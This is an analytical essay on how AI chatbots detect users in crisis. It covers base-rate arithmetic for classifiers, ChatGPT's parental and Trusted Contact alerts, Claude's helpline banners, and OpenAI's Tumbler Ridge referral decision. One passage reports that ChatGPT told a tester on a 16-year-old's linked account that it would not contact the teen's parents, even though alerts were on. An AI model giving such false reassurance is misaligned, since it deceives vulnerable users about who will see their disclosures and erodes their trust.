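Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot, to provide therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and their anxiety symptoms by 31%, and users improved more than the people on the waiting list.

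Staff monitored the messages during the Therabot trial. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. They did so after Therabot had replied, so they could correct a bad answer but not prevent the user from seeing it. The trial therefore measured the benefit of a chatbot with human supervision, and the same chatbot might have done worse without it.

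Fifteen safety interventions among 106 users is about one for every seven users. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 140,000 interventions every four weeks. Therabot's users all had symptoms or a high risk, so a general chatbot would need fewer interventions per user. Its staff still couldn't read every message to find the users who need help.

### A crisis classifier at a realistic base rate

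The health technology company Verily built a program that checks messages for eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, abuse, psychosis and violence. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis. The program flagged 99.0% of the crisis messages (its sensitivity) and left 99.2% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Because half the messages in this test described a crisis, about 99% of those it flagged did too (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

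The test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the harmless messages were about matters such as appointments, insurance and diet. Jokes about dying or requests for help with a sad story would have been much harder to tell apart from a crisis. On a second set of 794 messages about mental health, from the chip company NVIDIA, sensitivity stayed at 98.2%, but the share of harmless messages that the filter flagged rose from 0.8% to 14.1%.

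The table shows the PPV that each result implies at lower base rates. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate for single messages with signs of suicidal thoughts.

| Share of messages with a crisis | PPV with Verily's test results | PPV with the NVIDIA test results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 87% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3.4% |
| 0.05% | 5.8% | 0.35% |

If 0.05% of messages describe a crisis, a million messages contain 500 true cases. On Verily's results, the filter would flag about 495 of them, along with about 8,000 harmless messages, or 16 for each true case found. On the NVIDIA results, it would flag 491 true cases and about 141,000 harmless messages, or 287 for each. Nelson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own projections and recommend using the filter to screen messages for human review, not to act alone. Verily's filter also covers crises other than suicide,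 so its base rate is probably higher than 0.05%.

The number of test messages limits what a test can show about rare dangers. The filter wrongly flagged seven of Verily's 900 harmless messages. With so few errors, the true specificity could plausibly be from 98.4% to 99.6%, even if real messages resembled the simulated ones. At a base rate of 0.05%, that range corresponds to PPVs from 3% to 11%. To narrow the range, a company would need to test many more harmless messages, and they should come from ordinary use.

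The choice of test messages can also change which filter looks better. OpenAI's general moderation tool found only 42% of the crises in Verily's messages, but it raised one false alarm. If 0.5% of messages were crises, 68% of the messages it flagged would be real crises, compared with 38% for Verily's filter. On the NVIDIA messages, the tool found 88% of the crises, but at the same base rate, only about 4% or less of the messages flagged by either filter would be real crises.

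At a base rate of 0.05%, Verily's filter easily exceeds the 1% threshold from the earlier cost example if real messages resemble Verily's test set, but falls well below it if they resemble NVIDIA's.

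## ChatGPT's self-harm alerts: helplines, parents and trusted contacts

When a ChatGPT user seems to be suicidal, the chatbot can offer support and a helpline number. OpenAI can also alert a teenager's parent if their accounts are linked, or a friend or relative whom an adult user chose in advance. It has a separate process for referring threats to the police. OpenAI should require stronger evidence to send an alert than to show a helpline number, because a needless alert lets someone else know about a private conversation, while a needless number only distracts the user for a moment.

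### What sets off each response

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide and to encourage users who talk about it to contact a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. Nobody else has to see the conversation at this stage. Since May 2026 ChatGPT has also used "safety summaries", which carry warning signs over from earlier conversations. Clinicians advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long the model should use it.

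OpenAI introduced parental alerts on 29 September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts, the parent receives alerts unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), automatic systems look for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small trained team reviews what they find. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company expected some false alarms but preferred them to staying silent.

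OpenAI has since extended the alerts to teenagers whose accounts it has deactivated over violent threats (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds alerts about eating disorders and announces a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

The scheme for adults, Trusted Contact, started on 7 May 2026 and is off by default. To turn it on, the user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, who receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If that person declines or doesn't answer, the feature stays off and the user can choose someone else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement later.

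The monitoring described earlier can begin once the contact has accepted. When it flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to that person first. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human reviewers receive a conversation under this scheme only if the user has seen the warning. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

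If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. OpenAI's sample message says that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It includes nothing from the chat and warns that the system may have misread the user. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask directly about suicide, and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

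Notifying users before anyone reads their chat respects their privacy, but it means the human review protects the contact, but not the user, from false alarms. Every user the program flags by mistake still learns that ChatGPT may tell a friend they are suicidal. The notice also gives users in danger a chance to stop the alert, since they can remove the contact in their settings at any time.

### How many users are in danger

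In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so the estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used this estimate in September 2026. By then OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, which would mean at least 1.5 million people a week if the share has not changed.

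ChatGPT's model met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rate does not represent ordinary use. ABC7 Bay Area also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, which is a misreading of this result.

A calculation shows why, as OpenAI acknowledges, small differences in measurement can change such an estimate a good deal. Suppose a company estimates the base rate by running a classifier on everyone and correcting for false alarms:

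share in danger = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the classifier flags 1.141% of users and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% (a false-alarm rate of 1%), then 0.15% of users are in danger. With the same number of flags, the estimate rises to 0.26% if the specificity is really 99.1%, and falls to 0.04% if it is 98.9%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in either direction thus produces a sixfold range of estimates. OpenAI may measure prevalence differently, but any method that relies on a classifier has this problem. OpenAI also says that its later figures may not be comparable with these because its definitions and tools keep changing, so a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% might have nothing to do with users' mental health.

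OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

### Reviewing nine million flags

OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its monitoring, so the accuracy figures here are assumptions. Suppose a classifier checks all 800 million weekly users, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% per user per week. Of the 1.2 million users who show explicit signs, it flags 1.14 million and misses 60,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 798.8 million, or about 8 million people. About 12.5% of the 9.1 million weekly flags are therefore correct.

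At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 761,000 hours a week, the work of 19,000 full-time staff. About 4,500 reviewers would have to be on duty at any moment to keep up with new flags, and more at busy times.

A specificity of 99% over a whole week is also hard to achieve. If errors are independent, the system can wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 messages from someone who sends 50 a week. Verily's crisis filter, described in the previous section, wrongly flagged about one in 130 in an easy test. At that rate, about a third of safe users who send 50 messages a week would set off a false alarm each week.

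The company could cut the workload by raising the threshold to a setting with, say, 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Or it could keep the original threshold and run a second automatic test on the flagged conversations. Suppose that test passes 80% of the true flags and 8% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Design | True flags | False flags | PPV | Missed, of 1.2 million | Reviewers needed |
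|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1,140,000 | 7,988,000 | 12.5% | 60,000 | 19,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 840,000 | 799,000 | 51% | 360,000 | 3,400 |
| Original plus second test | 912,000 | 639,000 | 59% | 288,000 | 3,200 |
| Perfect classifier | 1,200,000 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 2,500 |

Both changes reduce the workload by more than four-fifths, but the stricter threshold misses another 300,000 people in danger and the second test another 228,000. The second test looks better partly because the example assumes that it makes different mistakes from the first. If both tests use the same text, a novelist's suicide scene that the first wrongly flags will often get past the second too. If the second test passed 40% of the false flags instead of 8%, its likelihood ratio would be only 2, the PPV would be 22%, and the company would need about 8,600 reviewers. The second test should therefore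 use new evidence, such as the user's answer to a direct question.

Even a perfect classifier would require 2,500 reviewers, but OpenAI calls its team small. One likely reason for the small team is that Trusted Contact covers only people who have enrolled. If 1% of users enrolled and they resembled other users, the original classifier would flag about 91,000 of them a week, enough work for 190 reviewers.

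OpenAI may also be looking for something narrower than explicit signs of planning or intent, which would reduce the number of true cases but not necessarily the number of flags. Suppose only a tenth of the 1.2 million people are in serious enough danger to justify an alert. If the classifier finds 95% of them and still produces 9.1 million flags, those flags include 114,000 such people, and the PPV falls to 1.2%. The narrower definition would help only if the classifier could distinguish people in serious danger from others who talk about suicide.

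### Why a banner can appear sooner than an alert

Anthropic takes a simpler approach with its chatbot, Claude. A small AI model checks conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner directs the user to helplines in their country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner without affecting their account, and Anthropic does not send their conversations to the helplines. A human gets involved only if the user decides to call. Like OpenAI with its parental alerts, Anthropic would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

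The cost formula shows why this preference is easier to defend for a banner than for an alert. An earlier example put the harm of a needless reading at 1 unit and that of a needless call to a parent at 20. Suppose a needless banner does 0.05 units of harm, and a banner shown to someone in danger does 20 units of good on average, because some of them call. The threshold is then

0.05 / (20 + 0.05) = 0.25%

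Suppose also that an alert to a relative does 80 units of good in a true case and 20 units of harm in a false one. Its threshold is

20 / (80 + 20) = 20%

With these invented numbers, the alert's threshold is 80 times the banner's, even though the alert does four times as much good when the danger is real. A company that used one threshold for both would send far too many alerts or show far too few banners.

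In the earlier example of the goodbye letter, a user who said it was for a story had a 3.2% chance of being in danger, which justifies a banner but not an alert. Further evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least 7.5 to raise the probability to 20%. So it makes sense for Claude's classifier to flag fiction, because a few people who say they are writing a story are hiding a plan, and most novelists can ignore a banner.

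An alert to a contact the user has chosen can have a lower threshold than other alerts, because that person is more likely to help, and less likely to react badly, than someone the company picks.

Banners can still become a nuisance if the same person keeps seeing them. Claude waits about two hours before showing another, so a novelist who works on a suicide scene all afternoon sees only a few. But the banner can't return if the user's state gets worse during those two hours, although Claude can still mention a helpline in its replies.

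ChatGPT's use of helplines seems less consistent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a product test from the US non-profit Common Sense Media, compared replies to the same messages before and after the launch of the teen version. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which messages needed a crisis resource. Among those that did, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for messages about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for messages about depression. Yet ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. As with ChatGPT Health's banner, the offers of help did not match the level of danger. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the decline.

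After the launch, ChatGPT also largely stopped asking questions when it replied to messages that called for a crisis resource. Almost every reply had previously contained a question, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. This leaves less evidence for deciding whether to alert a parent.

### Do parents receive the alerts?

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested the alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen accounts for four invented teenagers and linked each account to a parent's. They explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from five minutes to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert.

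In a longer test that ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two were about an account that the testers used before the teen version came out, and they arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two were about an account used afterwards, and both arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had just happened.

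The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputes the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, the company replied that a new link between accounts can take hours to become active and that most of the conversations may have ended before then. It had told the testers that the delay was about three hours. They checked and found that some accounts had passed that point and others had not.

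OpenAI's objection weakens the test but doesn't refute it. If only six of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and the system alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of six misses in a row would be less than 2%. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the accounts followed only four scripts and the same feature of a script could have caused several misses. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a system that reliably alerts parents when a teenager first describes a crisis.

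The claim about account history has less support because it depends on two accounts that received alerts. Each account contained hundreds of messages, so there were many more chances to trigger an alert. The testers could separate the two explanations by linking accounts, filling some with weeks of homework questions and others with weeks of distress, and then sending the same message from every account.

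In the same organisation's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. That would be harder for ChatGPT to match, because a mental health app has fewer users and a higher base rate of users at risk, so the same number of reviewers can read a larger share of its flags.

An alert also may not have been right in every scripted case. One invented teenager, a 14-year-old, lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting this father could have put a real child in more danger. A reviewer who read the conversation might instead have looked for another adult or called a child protection service.

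### Who signs up

An alert can't reach anyone if the user has not enrolled. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, and several other users had used ChatGPT without learning of the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When asked about the feature in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested it might belong to another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

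It may be too late to set up a trusted contact in an emergency, because the user has to name someone and wait for that person to accept. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she was unsure that a chatbot could persuade them to involve anyone.

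Others want the feature. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, runs support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In focus groups, members said it would help to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow.

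Enrolment can matter more than the accuracy of the classifier. Suppose 5% of users in danger have a contact, the program flags 95% of them, reviewers forward 80% of those, and the contact reaches the user in time in half of the cases. The scheme then helps

0.05 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 1.9%

of all users in danger. A perfect classifier would raise this to 2.0%, whereas doubling enrolment would raise it to 3.8%. OpenAI could probably achieve more by showing every new user the feature than by improving its detection.

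Parental alerts have the same problem, since they work only if a family has linked its accounts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because parents don't understand them or don't use them. Teenagers can also register as adults. OpenAI tries to identify such accounts from how people use them, but when testers sent about 1,000 messages from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sometimes saying they were 13, ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version.

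### When an alert does harm

A trusted contact may turn out to be unsafe, even though users choose their own. A user may name a partner who later becomes abusive, and may forget to change the setting. OpenAI could reduce this risk by occasionally asking users to confirm their choice.

The alert leaves out the chat, which limits what an unsafe contact learns but also prevents a good contact from knowing whether the user mentioned suicide in passing or described a plan for that night. OpenAI advises contacts to call the police if they believe the danger is immediate, and an anxious contact who can't reach the user may do so. The alert would then have led to a police visit without OpenAI deciding that one was necessary.

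Some people may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if it might tell someone. Adults who object to Trusted Contact can choose not to enrol, and those who enrol know what they agreed to. Teenagers have less choice, because their parent is told if they unlink the accounts. A teenager can avoid the alerts by opening another account, but then no adult would be alerted to a crisis.

False reassurance could damage teenagers' trust more than the alerts themselves. In one test on a 16-year-old's linked account, ChatGPT said it would not contact the teenager's parents, although parental alerts were on. A teenager who believed this and then learned that a parent had been alerted might never discuss self-harm with a chatbot again, and might be slower to tell a counsellor.

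### The missing error rates

OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent and a target for how quickly it reviews such cases, but not its classifier's sensitivity or positive predictive value (PPV). The Youth AI Safety Institute found no safety data on individual features that parents, schools or independent evaluators could use to check OpenAI's promises about the teen version. Anthropic reports that its models from late 2025 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of longer conversations. Those figures measure Claude's replies, not the separate classifier that triggers the banner.

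OpenAI measures how users respond to some of its other safety features. In its first report on teenagers, published the same day as the test results, OpenAI said that nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. It could publish similar figures for alerts, starting with the share of flagged conversations in which reviewers agree there is a serious concern. That share would be a rough estimate of the PPV, which outsiders could use in place of the assumed 12.5%.

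## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flagged conversation that was not passed to police

OpenAI can alert a parent or a trusted contact only if someone has set up the link in advance, but it can report a threat of violence to the police without the user's agreement. In its best-known decision of this kind, it banned an account in June 2025 without telling the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia.

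### From the flag to the attack

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automatic system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police, according to the letter. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

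On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils at the local secondary school, and died by suicide. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack. She had still used ChatGPT after the ban, and OpenAI found this out only when her name became public.

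O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff. But according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the user had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

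The lawsuits that followed contain more specific allegations, which no court has tested. British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Victims' families and other plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed it showed a credible threat of serious physical harm (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

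The argument inside OpenAI was apparently about more than one account. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal story, says that staff wanted to alert the police more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then usual, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

Outsiders can't judge which side read the account correctly, because the thousands of messages that the attacker exchanged with ChatGPT are still secret. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them, and its lawyers are trying to stop their release.

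### How OpenAI changed its rule

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Its April 2026 policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk", but the evidence that reviewers need has changed. O'Leary wrote that the criteria had become more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

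An invented example shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 accounts that contain violent messages, and 100 of the users are really planning an attack. Of those 100, 60% mention a target, 50% a weapon and 30% a time. Among the other users, who include novelists and people venting anger, the figures are 10%, 10% and 5%. If the three details occur independently, two possible rules give these results:

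| Rule | Real plans referred | Harmless users referred | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three details | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| At least two details | 45 | 1,898 | 2.3% |

The strict rule misses 91 of the 100 plans, because few people reveal everything. The looser rule finds five times as many plans as the strict rule but refers 38 times as many harmless people. That is about 51 more harmless people referred for each extra plan found. OpenAI has not published how its reviewers weigh these details, so outsiders cannot tell how far its threshold has moved.

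Requiring a threat to be "imminent" also excludes people who become dangerous later. The attack came eight months after the ban, and the user may not have had a plan in June, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly and still missed the case. Extending the rule to cover threats within the next year could catch more such cases, but it would also take in many more people whose anger passes.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed them before the attack. If so, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, starting with those its reviewers had disagreed about. O'Leary did not mention any such check. A company that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that fell just below the old one, since some of the people involved may still be in danger or dangerous.

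### The stages of review

OpenAI's April 2026 policy describes a sequence of decisions. The account's history fits most of that sequence, though the process may have been different in June 2025.

| Stage | What happens | The June 2025 account |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Programs scan messages and behaviour for signs of harm | Flagged |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged activity in context, then dismiss it, act on a breach of the rules or escalate it | Banned |
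| Investigation | Staff assess a limited number of serious cases using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on hard ones | Staff debated a referral |
| Police referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk | No referral |

OpenAI's automatic system flagged the conversation. The failure came later, when people who had seen the messages decided what to do about them. O'Leary promised periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automatic systems. Those checks may help in other cases, but a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome in this one.

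Each stage can only remove true cases from those the earlier stages found. Suppose a program flags 90% of dangerous users, reviewers recommend referring 80% of those, and managers approve half of the recommendations. The police would then learn of 36% of dangerous users. A program that flagged every dangerous user would raise this to 40%, while managers who approved 90% of the recommendations would raise it to 65%. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the threshold its managers applied determined whether OpenAI told the police, regardless of what its reviewers thought.

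More referrals also require more careful reading, and a looser rule will achieve little if reviewers reach the conversation a week late. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

A ban is a poor substitute for a handover. It closes one account but brings in nobody who could help the user or protect others, and the company may lose track of someone it has just judged alarming.

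### Would a report have prevented the attack?

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. A call might have, but the police already knew the attacker. The Wall Street Journal reports that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it.

Officers who knew this history and had already intervened might have done nothing new after a call from OpenAI. Or the violent messages might have been the evidence they were missing, since they already knew about the guns. Suppose the messages alone implied a 0.1% chance of an attack, and a history like this one is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people who write such messages. Together they would imply a chance of about 2%, a figure that neither OpenAI nor the police could have reached alone.

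The second possibility supports letting a company ask the police whether they already know a user before anyone decides on a visit. Asking would do less harm than sending officers to the door, but the company would have to give the police about a thousand names for each future attacker, and some officers would probably visit anyway.

### Why one miss can't set the threshold

The Tumbler Ridge account became publicly known because its owner later killed people. If other users wrote similar messages and never hurt anyone, the public doesn't know about their accounts. The case therefore shows that OpenAI's old rule could miss a future killer, but so could any rule that doesn't refer every user to the police.

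To choose a threshold, OpenAI would need to know how many similar accounts there are for each attack, how often a police report prevents an attack, and how much harm a needless report does. Suppose that preventing a mass shooting does 100,000 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm. If a visit prevents one attack in ten, the average good done by reporting a real attacker (B) is 10,000 times the harm of a false alarm (C), and the threshold is about 0.01%. If a visit prevents only one attack in a hundred, the threshold is about 0.1%.

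| Similar accounts per attack | Chance of an attack | Refer if visits prevent 1 in 10? | Refer if visits prevent 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | No | No |

In the middle row, police would make about 50,000 needless visits for every attack they prevented. Under the formula, this is justified when visits prevent one attack in ten, because an attack in the example has 100,000 times the weight of a needless visit. A reader who finds this unacceptable could give needless visits more weight. Similar messages may also precede other violence, such as an assault on a relative, which would justify a lower threshold than mass shootings alone would.

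OpenAI could estimate the first of these numbers by taking accounts that its reviewers debated but did not refer, and finding out how many of the owners later faced charges for serious violence. Showing that the rate is low would require a large sample. If none of 3,000 such people had attacked anyone, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 people. The police or courts would also have to match names to trace them, which would intrude on the lives of people who had mostly done nothing wrong.

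### Judging the decision in hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Anyone who now reads that a future school shooter described gun violence to a chatbot is likely to find the warning obvious. But reviewers in June 2025 saw those messages among many from other people, some of whom were writing thrillers or playing games.

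However, OpenAI staff raised the alarm months before the attack, so hindsight can't explain their concern. That concern is the best evidence that the account stood out, but its strength depends on how often the same employees urged a referral to police. It would be much more informative if they did so in 40 cases a year than in 4,000.

OpenAI could test this by removing identifying details from the account, mixing it with 99 others that it banned for violent content at about the same time, and asking reviewers who don't recognise it to rank all 100 by danger. If they consistently put it in the top three, a rule could have caught it while referring few other people. If they put it in the middle, any rule that caught it would also have referred about half of the others.

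O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account has the same problem. A company can always adjust its criteria until they catch a case it already knows about, just as a suicide prediction model looks better on the data used to build it. The new criteria need to be tested on accounts whose outcomes nobody knew when the criteria were written.

### Two hundred referrals in three months

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". By then the company was using the looser criteria, and it has since reported far more users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, counts more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026.

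At that pace, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, at least 27 times the old figure of 15 to 30. ChatGPT's audience grew by perhaps a quarter between October 2025 and September 2026, which explains little of the increase. The lower threshold probably explains most of it, though better detection or a broader definition of a referral could also have contributed.

OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo points out, the company did not say how many accounts it had reviewed, which countries' police received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges. Without the number of accounts reviewed, nobody can tell how selective the referrals were. Their positive predictive value (PPV) is also unknown because, as with Facebook's count of wellness checks, the total was given without outcomes. OpenAI has promised a regular safety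 report but has not listed the figures it will contain.

OpenAI gave two examples through links to news stories, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

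The man denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change the meaning of his messages, for example if ChatGPT had suggested a story or kept steering the conversation back to violence. A reviewer at OpenAI can read both sides of the conversation, and the police and the courts should be able to as well.

Nobody can yet say whether the Brazilian case was a true alarm or a false one. The arrest may have saved a child's life, or a man who posed no danger may have lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son. The absence of an attack fits both possibilities, and even a conviction for making threats would not prove that he would have carried them out. If the 54 days ran without a break until his release, he was in custody from about 20 June, so the case can't be one of the 200 or more referrals in the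 third quarter.

### The lawsuits and a therapist's duty

In early September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September the province said it had filed its own lawsuit in California. In reply, OpenAI called the attack "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it was committed to working with governments and police. It had already argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia, where the shooting raised questions about policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation.

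In November, OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports that they argue the Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued in October that such a duty exists because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. He relied on a California rule that therapists must protect people their patients threaten.

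That rule comes from the Tarasoff case. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He alerted the campus police, who questioned the student, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when therapists conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should conclude it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim.

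The psychologist reported the threat to the police, which OpenAI declined to do, and Tarasoff still died. A report helps only if the police respond effectively, and in some cases warning the intended victim would help more. A chatbot company can seldom do that, because it may not know who the victim is or how to reach them.

OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. A reviewer's job also differs from a therapist's in practice. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and has perhaps a few dozen patients. OpenAI has more than a billion users, and a reviewer usually knows them only through their activity on ChatGPT. Even if reviewers recognised danger as well as therapists do, they would raise many more false alarms for each true case, because a smaller share of users are dangerous.

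In 1985 California limited therapists' liability under this duty to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's new criteria don't require the user to mention a target, so the company now says it will report some people whom a Californian therapist would have no legal duty to report. The sealed records would show whether the Tumbler Ridge messages identified a victim.

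Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, compares AI companies with banks and health professionals. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, but no clear legal framework sets out when an AI company must report a dangerous user. Giansante argues that companies that set their own thresholds, and face no consequences for getting them wrong, will tend to do nothing. That may have been true in 2025, but with 41 lawsuits over one missed case, and none mentioned over a needless referral, OpenAI now has more reason to report too many people than too few.

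### The case against a lower bar

OpenAI gave the main objection to reporting more users when it told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs privacy, and the distress that needless police involvement causes individuals and families, against the risk of violence. The Tennessee case described earlier, in which police arrested a 13-year-old over a joke, shows how serious that harm can be.

Many people also have good reasons to write about violence. Futurism quotes Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, who worries that reports to the police could compromise lawyers' confidentiality, since criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes. A novelist or a victim of abuse could also be flagged. Altman has called for ChatGPT conversations to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. But a therapist's confidentiality is subject to the Tarasoff exception, and OpenAI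 denies that the corresponding duty applies to it.

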